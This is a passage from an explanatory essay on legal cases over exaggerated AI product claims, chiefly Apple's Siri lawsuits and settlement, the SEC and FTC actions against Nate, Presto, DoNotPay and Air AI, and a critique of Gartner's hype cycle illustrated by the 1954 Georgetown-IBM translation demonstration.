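"Available now" is a statement of fact that a buyer can check the same day, while "coming next year" is a forecast, which isn't false just because it turns out wrong. A forecast can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or withholds known facts that undermine it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who hear an opinion expect it to fit the information the speaker has. An executive who promised a spring release after the engineers had ruled it out would risk liability on either ground.

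American lawyers use the term "puffery" for sales talk that is too vague to test. Courts assume that sensible buyers do not rely on it. Apple's 2011 description of Siri as "the coolest feature" of a new iPhone is a typical example.

What else the accuser has to prove depends on the kind of law.

| Law | Who brings the case | What they must show | Must the company have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California consumer law | Buyers or public prosecutors | Advertising likely to deceive a reasonable consumer; buyers must also show that they relied on it and lost money | Usually not |
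| Common-law fraud | The person deceived | A false statement, justified reliance on it and a loss | Yes, or been reckless |
| Securities fraud | Investors, regulators or prosecutors | A misleading statement that mattered to investors; private investors must also show that it caused their loss | Yes, or been reckless |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choice | No |

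Buyers often find reliance the hardest part to prove, because they may have to say which advertisements they saw and believed. Investors in widely traded shares have an easier time, since courts usually presume that the share price reflects what a company says in public. But when these investors sue over a forecast, they generally also have to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false, and a company that attached meaningful warnings may avoid liability even then.

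### The first Siri lawsuit

Four buyers of the iPhone 4S sued Apple in 2012 over the original Siri. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2014) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what Apple had shown them. At a press conference in October 2011, a presenter asked Siri to set an alarm, find a restaurant and report the weather, and Siri handled every request correctly. The presenter also said that Siri was still in beta and that people couldn't ask it everything. Seven of the phone's ten television commercials were entirely about Siri. Each of the seven showed quick, correct answers and ended with the words "sequences shortened".

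Siri worked less well for the plaintiffs at home than in Apple's commercials. When one plaintiff, Daniel Balassone, asked how to play an A chord, much as a guitarist does in one commercial, Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart". A Huffington Post blogger repeated that commercial's seven requests word for word, and Siri handled two of them on the first try. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had led them to expect Siri to do such things "on a consistent basis".

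Judge Claudia Wilken dismissed the Siri lawsuit against Apple in February 2014. According to Courthouse News' *9th Circ. Agrees Class Has No Case With Siri*, she found that the plaintiffs had failed to identify particular statements and explain why each was false. She also thought viewers would understand that commercials rarely include failed attempts. She wrote that an advertisement that "merely demonstrates" a feature is unlikely to deceive a reasonable consumer unless the company promises a certain level of performance. AppleInsider's *Court grants Apple's motion to dismiss Siri misrepresentation lawsuit* adds that she called Apple's claims puffery.

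In February 2016, two of three appeal judges agreed with her, holding that "merely pointing to product demonstrations" did not show that Apple had fraudulently promised consistency. The third, Barry Silverman, disagreed. He said the plaintiffs had complained that Siri did not work as *advertised*, which in a false advertising case is very different from not working as they expected. Apple argued that the commercials never specifically promised consistent performance, which he called "baloney". According to Truth in Advertising, the court refused in May to rehear the case.

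The appeal judges did not publish their opinion as a precedent, so it does not bind later courts. They also considered Apple's advertising as a whole and did not rule separately on the press conference. Still, their reasoning discourages companies from stating a success rate, because that gives customers something definite to sue over, while a company that shows only successes and gives no figure has a ready defence. Silverman's objection seems particularly strong for the guitar commercial, because the blogger had used Apple's own script.

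### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company announced a long delay to the personal Siri. Seven related suits followed, and the court combined them. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe the case in Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The combined complaint named 69 plaintiffs and made 54 claims, mostly under state consumer protection laws. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had shown the features as fully working when customers could not use them, and that buyers would have paid less or bought nothing had they known.

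The iPhone 4S came with a Siri that worked some of the time, so the first case was about how often it worked. People who bought an iPhone 16 in its first months got no version of the features in the Bella Ramsey commercial. Their lawyers could therefore argue about availability without having to persuade a judge that a demonstration implies a success rate, and Apple had already announced that the features were not ready.

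Apple still had serious defences when it asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. It had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and had told customers from the start that features would arrive over time. It argued that the plaintiffs had not properly shown that they relied on the Siri advertising, and that people buy new phones for many other reasons. It also argued that buyers would have no loss to claim once a free update delivered the features. A federal court in California had used similar reasoning in 2013, when it refused to let Hewlett-Packard customers sue as a group because a software update had given them what they paid for.

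Judge Noël Wise never ruled on these arguments, because the two sides reached an agreement in principle that December.

The plaintiffs' experts had meanwhile estimated the loss using a conjoint survey by Steven Gaskin, in which people choose between products with different features and prices, and their choices are used to calculate how much each feature is worth. He concluded that an AI-enhanced Siri added 5.5% to the price of an iPhone. At an average price of about $1,110, that came to $61.06 per phone, or $2.26 billion for about 37 million phones. The estimate comes from one side of the case and compares a phone with the new Siri to a phone without it. Apple pointed out that a feature that arrives late is a smaller loss to the buyer than one that never arrives.

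### The $250 million settlement

The settlement covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. The plaintiffs had originally started the period on 13 September 2024, but the negotiators moved the start to 10 June, the day of Apple's WWDC presentation, and added the two iPhone 15 models. The settlement therefore includes people who bought a phone before the iPhone 16 campaign began, though nobody had to prove that the presentation itself misled them.

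Claimants must confirm that they expected one of the new Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive it. The standard payment is $25 per phone. It can rise to $95 if few people claim, or fall if very many do. The deadline for claims, objections and opt-outs is 21 December 2026, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026).

Lawyers' fees come out of the fund first. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would ask for up to $70 million, or 28% of the fund, and estimated other costs at about $6 million. That would leave roughly $174 million for buyers.

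| Phones claimed for | Share of all eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | Less than $5 |

In November the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06, the full loss their experts had estimated. The settlement is worth only 11% of the estimated total loss, but the lawyers expect very few claims. At $61 a phone, the money would cover about 8% of the eligible phones.

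Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, considers $25 poor consolation for someone who spent over $800 on a phone because of these features, but isn't sure what would be better. A longer return period would do little for people who no longer have their old phone. Many claimants will have both the money and the features, since Siri AI reached their phones in September 2026, four months after the settlement.

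Judge Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Five of the plaintiffs had opposed it because they thought some buyers' claims were worth much more than others. Wise disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), reasoning that the features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone. She will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027. If she approves the settlement, payments will go out 60 days after it takes effect, though an appeal would delay them.

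Apple admitted no wrongdoing. Lake quotes its statement that it settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" so that it could concentrate on its work. Wise makes clear in her order that she has not decided who was right. Apple was willing to pay the sum to end the case, but companies sometimes settle cases they might have won. If the case had gone to a ruling, Apple's lawyers could have cited the dismissal of the first Siri suit, though it is unknown how much that would have helped.

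### The words "available now"

The National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, examined Apple's claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". According to Clarkson Law Firm's summary, the division found that Apple used the phrase to tell customers that the updated Siri was available when the phone went on sale, which was untrue. In April 2025 the division recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with the finding but said it would follow the recommendation.

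The division cannot fine a company or order it to pay customers, and its opinion does not bind a court. Its reasoning is still the clearest in the personal Siri dispute, because the division had to consider only what a present-tense claim meant to an ordinary reader, not how well the prototype worked or what Apple's executives believed about the schedule.

### What the shareholders must prove

Those beliefs are central to the shareholders' cases. Apple shareholder Eric Tucker sued on 20 June 2025. He alleged that Apple and its executives promoted Siri abilities that did not exist or were undeveloped, and that this helped to sell the iPhone 16 and inflated the share price, according to The Fashion Law's *Investor Lawsuit Targets Apple's "Misleading" Claims About AI Venture*.

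South Korea's National Pension Service now leads a shareholder case about the same events, also before Judge Wise. Its lawyers' summary, Kessler Topaz's *Apple, Inc*, describes a January 2026 complaint against Apple, its chief executive Tim Cook, Craig Federighi and three other executives. The fund alleges that in June 2024 Apple barely had a working prototype and announced the features with video mock-ups. It says Apple's share price fell sharply after Apple delayed them in March 2025. The complaint also accuses Apple of misleading investors about an unrelated court order on its App Store, so a payout would not show how much the Siri allegations alone were worth.

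On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss this case. According to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple argues that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. Kessler Topaz notes that both sides have finished their written arguments and that the case can go to trial only if it survives Apple's motion. The settlement with iPhone buyers does not affect this case.

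Apple's loose wording in 2024 may help it in this case. The fund says Apple claimed the features would launch with the iPhone 16 that autumn, but Apple's written announcement had allowed another year for some of them. Later statements could be harder to defend, because by early 2025 Federighi was telling other executives that the features did not work as advertised. Anyone who kept promoting them after hearing that could not easily claim not to have known.

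### People doing the software's work

Nate was a shopping app that promised to buy things from any online shop with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought a civil case the same day. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. The prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many at a call centre in the Philippines, filled in the orders by hand. An indictment contains only allegations, which prosecutors have to prove.

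Nate's customers received what they ordered, and a demonstration of the app could have looked perfect. The alleged fraud was against investors, who would value a company very differently if a worker had to complete each sale. Google and Facebook also used people to help run their assistants, but both disclosed this in writing from the start.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system, Presto Voice, that took orders at drive-through windows. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, when the vast majority of orders required human intervention. For a time, Presto had also failed to disclose that the speech technology in its installed units belonged to another company.

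Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC told it not to break the law again but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. The SEC relied partly on a rule that covers careless statements as well as deliberate ones, so it did not have to show that anyone at Presto meant to deceive. The order is more informative than a private settlement because it sets out the SEC's findings, although no court tested them at trial.

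### Claims that nobody had tested

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not employed lawyers to check it. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also cannot claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The company settled without admitting the allegations.

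In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold phone conversations and replace human sales and customer service staff. Much of the case concerns the company's financial promises rather than its technology. The FTC alleged that Air AI misled small businesses about how much they would earn by using or reselling its products, and failed to honour its refund guarantees. It said some customers lost as much as $250,000. Like the charges in Saniger's indictment, these were allegations that the government still had to prove when it filed them.

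The FTC's approach to DoNotPay is stricter than Wilken's approach to Siri. Under the FTC's rules, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it advertises, so a claim made without any testing can be unlawful even if the product turns out to work well. The rule was easy to apply to DoNotPay because the company had compared its chatbot with a lawyer. A film of an assistant booking a table makes no such comparison in words, but the FTC also holds advertisers responsible for what they imply.

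## Do these cases follow a hype cycle?

These cases follow a hype cycle only loosely. The research and advisory firm Gartner describes new technologies as going through excitement, disappointment and slow recovery, and the stories of Duplex and the personal Siri closely resemble this pattern. But researchers who tested Gartner's model criticised it strongly, and both companies replaced the technology they had demonstrated instead of gradually perfecting it.

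### Gartner's five stages

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, during her first year as a Gartner analyst. The curve shoots up, drops, then climbs slowly to a level stretch. Gartner divides it into five stages:

1. Innovation trigger: early trials and press interest bring publicity, often before a usable product exists.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: a number of successes make news, often alongside many failures, and some companies adopt the technology.
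3. Trough of disillusionment: interest falls as trials disappoint, and some suppliers fail.
4. Slope of enlightenment: suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products, and more customers understand what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

The hype cycle's horizontal axis is time. Gartner used to label the vertical axis "visibility" and now labels it "expectations", but the two can move in opposite directions. When Apple delayed the personal Siri in March 2025, the technology press covered the feature widely while people's hopes for it were falling, so it would have been high on a chart of visibility but heading for the trough on a chart of expectations.

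Fenn's shape combines a hump, which represents early enthusiasm and the disappointment after it, with an S-curve, which represents a product that improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Some invented figures show how much the result depends on the S-curve. Suppose novelty adds 40, 100, 60, 20, 0 and 0 points to expectations over six years, and the product's usefulness adds more.

| Product | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
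|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never useful | 40 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful slowly (adds 0, 0, 10, 20, 50, 80) | 40 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Useful quickly (adds 0, 30, 60, 80, 80, 80) | 40 | 130 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Only the slowly improving product goes through every stage of Gartner's hype cycle. Expectations for the quickly improving product settle at a plateau without a trough, and expectations for the useless one never recover. An observer in year 3 can't tell the three products apart just from seeing expectations fall.

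Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgement, not by formula. Pollock and Williams's book *After Hype* draws on interviews with analysts who described arguing with dozens of colleagues over where each dot belonged. The analysts' evidence included conversations with clients and suppliers, press coverage and Google search trends. One analyst said they never moved a dot backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, but BigDATAwire noticed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) moved backwards between the 2024 and 2025 charts. Experienced analysts may well judge better than a formula would, but nobody outside the firm can check their work by repeating it.

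### Where Gartner places AI agents

In August 2025 Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations. It defined them as autonomous or semi-autonomous software that perceives, decides and acts to achieve goals, which is broad enough to cover both Duplex and the new Siri. A year later Gartner gave agents their own chart, and *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* again put agentic AI at the peak and described fully autonomous agents as unready for most business uses. In the survey it cites, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years.

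Those expectations are forecasts by the people who would have to do the work, so the planning fallacy applies to them too. Gartner (2026) itself expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control.

Saying that agents are at the peak also lumps together products in very different states. A programming agent that finishes a week's work and a telephone assistant that calls only verified American businesses are both agents, but they have little else in common. Gartner acknowledges these differences and places the parts of agentic AI at different points on the curve.

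A technology's fall on Gartner's hype cycle is weak evidence about its abilities. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* placed generative AI in the trough that follows the peak, and by 2025 it had disappeared from the chart that BigDATAwire examined. The models were improving rapidly throughout.

I-Connect007's *Seven Technologies to Reach Mainstream Adoption* reports an earlier Gartner prediction that chatbots and virtual assistants were two to five years from the mainstream. Gartner expected these assistants to observe people's behaviour, predict what they needed and recommend actions. The forecast was much too early for assistants that do all of this, though assistants have long been mainstream if the term includes speakers that set timers.

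### How well has the model held up?

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and electricity from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and internet searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and recommended that Gartner adopt an explicit mathematical model so that it could measure what it was plotting. Three technologies are a small sample, and article counts are a better measure of visibility than of expectations. But the lack of a measurable definition is a serious fault whatever the sample, because without one almost any history can fit the curve.

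In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of how technologies develop, without assuming they always come in Gartner's order. Steinert worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

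The third review is by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had marketed software for two decades and could find no retrospective of Gartner's main annual chart. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints its opening. Mullany checked what had become of more than 200 technologies on the charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". Only a handful of the technologies had moved predictably along the whole curve, and more than 50 had appeared in only one year.

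One of the misses directly concerns assistants. The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition already approaching the plateau. A passage in *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), an online discussion of Mullany's review, objects that the technology was far from mature, and that software possibly matched people only about two decades later, after breakthroughs in deep learning. Other technologies remained distant. Mullany found that quantum computing was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was when he wrote, according to Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017).

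Mullany's review is informal and the work of one reader, and a technology may leave Gartner's chart without leaving the market. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that they now remove entries after three years to make room for new ones. This makes the charts more useful to clients but harder to test, because most technologies take more than three years to go from demonstration to ordinary use.

### Promises that become requirements

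Sociologists of technology explain hype differently, arguing that promises help to cause what happens next. Scholars founded the Expectations Network in 2002 to study this. They accept that early hype often goes far beyond the results, but they are more interested in what people do because of it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and the work still needs funding.

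Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) brought this research together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. One of them, Harro van Lente, had earlier described how a promise turns into a requirement. A company or laboratory says that something will soon be possible. Investors, staff and partners commit money and time on that basis, and competitors start work so as not to be left behind. The people who made the promise then can't easily drop it, because others have planned around it, and it becomes a specification that engineers have to meet. Even if the first attempt fails, it may still determine what everyone builds.

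Much of the personal Siri story fits this. Apple scrapped the software meant to provide the three abilities it announced in 2024, and built its second architecture to deliver the same three. It had used them to sell phones and had asked other companies to prepare their apps for them. Critics of Duplex pressed Google into promising that the software would identify itself, a requirement Google had not planned to announce. Every call by Duplex's successor now opens with a disclosure.

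But it is hard to say what Apple would have done without the promise. Phone makers have an obvious reason to want an assistant that can search a user's messages, and Apple's competitors were building similar products. The theory is also nearly as hard to refute as Gartner's, since its supporters can say a promise influenced the outcome whether the product succeeded or failed. Its advantage is that it directs attention to things a historian can look up, such as who committed money after an announcement and which plans changed.

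Both accounts can also be partly right. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that large American banks had spent innovation budgets according to Gartner's charts. If enough customers do that, a technology in the trough may lose funding because Gartner placed it there.

### The translation demonstration of 1954

The closest early precedent is a machine translation demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. The machine translated more than 60 sentences, many about chemistry, and the story made the front page of The New York Times.

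The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. One rule dealt with word order. Russian reverses the words for "major general", so the team attached code numbers to both words in the program's dictionary, and the computer swapped them whenever they appeared together. Under other rules, the program chose between two translations of a word by checking the neighbouring words. It did not analyse sentence structure, and the team had chosen the demonstration sentences to suit the rules. In the terms used for AI assistants, this was a live, scripted demonstration of real software in a very small domain.

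Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might translate several languages in important fields. Many later cases show the same combination of an accurate description of the software and a poor forecast.

American government agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science, later spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Real documents were far harder to translate than the sentences chosen for the demonstration. A larger dictionary gave the computer more meanings to choose between, and new rules interfered with old ones. Georgetown lost its main government funding in 1963.

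In 1964 the agencies funding the research asked for an independent assessment. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". The committee recommended funding basic research on language and tools to help translators, but American funding for machine translation itself largely stopped for more than a decade.

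Up to this point the history follows Gartner's curve closely, with a trigger in 1954, a peak of spending and a trough in 1966. It also supports the sociologists' account, because funders invested on the strength of the promise and withdrew when it failed. Researchers who might have made progress in the 1970s had much less money, so the trough partly caused the delay that followed. Still, ALPAC's judgement about the near future was sound, because computers then lacked the memory and the digitised text that the successful methods later needed.

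### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, used the history of such projects to attack what he called the first-step fallacy. This is the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, which no amount of climbing could achieve.

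Dreyfus took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a former machine translation researcher who had come to doubt that computers alone could ever translate as well as people. In 1960 Bar-Hillel offered a short test in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The test sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, because it would need something like a universal encyclopedia.

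Machine translation did eventually work. Systran, whose founder had worked on the Georgetown project, was producing rough but useful translations of Russian for the US Air Force by 1970. In 1977 a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts, whose tiny vocabulary made them easier to translate. Around 1990, IBM researchers began building systems that learned statistically from large collections of existing translations, and Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. Today's language models easily handle Bar-Hillel's playpen example without a hand-written encyclopedia.

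This refutes Bar-Hillel's prediction that the goal was out of reach, but it does much less to weaken the first-step fallacy argument. The neural networks of 2016 did not develop from the 1954 program's six rules and 250 words, so that program was a poor basis for estimating how much work remained. Systran is a harder case for Dreyfus because it extended the early approach and people used it. An early approach can produce something useful without reaching the original goal, and the 1954 demonstration alone couldn't show how far this one would get.

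### Duplex and Siri on the curve

A proper test would count articles and searches month by month, as Steinert and Leifer did. From a rough reading of the press coverage, attention to Duplex seems to have peaked in May and June 2018, declined, and risen again when The New York Times tested it a year later. When Google started offering haircut bookings in October 2020, the launch got almost no attention.

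Duplex does not fit the trough in Gartner's hype cycle, where interest falls because trials fail. It expanded from four cities to 43 states while public interest was fading, and it passed a million bookings on an updated version of the original technology. Interest probably faded just because people had got used to it.

Siri fits the hype cycle better. Expectations were high in June 2024, collapsed in March 2025 and recovered when reviewers tried the finished product in 2026. But in Gartner's model, recovery depends on customers learning from a disappointing first generation while suppliers improve it. No customer used Apple's first version of these features, because Apple abandoned that design.

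Whether this is one cycle or two depends on how the technology is defined. If it is "assistants that act on personal data", Siri went through a peak, a trough and a recovery in little more than two years. If it is the software Apple filmed in 2024, it peaked, failed and never recovered. The definition also matters for Duplex, because telephone booking survived but the specially trained networks behind it did not. An analyst who chooses the broad definition after the fact can find a recovery in nearly any field, including translation, where it took half a century.

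Replacement explains these cases better than the hype cycle does. The maker of a product on the slope of enlightenment mainly needs time and customer feedback, but if the design has reached its limit, the delivery date depends on when someone finds a better method, possibly at another company. According to Craig Federighi, the first Siri design had reached its limit.

Disappointment with these products was also a poor guide to progress in the field. When Apple announced the Siri delay in March 2025, the leading model failed about half the time on software tasks that take a person roughly an hour. By November 2026 the best models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. Anyone who took the delay as a sign that agents had stalled would have been badly wrong, as would anyone who concluded in 2019, from Google's use of call-centre workers, that software would never manage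 unfamiliar calls.

Apple and Amazon both struggled to make an assistant work reliably with other companies' software. A product's failure can be good evidence of a particular obstacle like this one, even when it is almost no help in predicting how quickly models will improve.

### Product, company and technology

Much of the confusion comes from using "hype" for claims about products, companies and technologies alike. Customers can check a claim about a product, such as "Siri will find your mother's flight within a year", on a known date. A claim about a company, such as "Apple has caught up in AI", interests investors and job applicants as much as customers. No single company can prove or disprove a claim about a technology, such as "Agents will soon do most office work".

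One of these claims can fail while another holds. In 2025 the claim about Siri failed while agents in general were advancing fast. Apple then delivered the product with help from a competitor's models, which improved the product but didn't show that Apple's own models had caught up. In 1954 the IBM computer translated the sentences, so the description of the program was correct, but the forecast for the technology failed.

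People also confuse claims about a product with claims about the whole field. A company gains if people admire the field and assume its unfinished product is just as good, and critics do the reverse when they treat one late product as proof that the field has achieved nothing. Gartner's forecast that organisations will cancel 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 will invite the same mistake. Even if the forecast is right, many of those organisations may have chosen the wrong task or spent too much, and the agents on sale by then may still be far better than the ones they gave up on.
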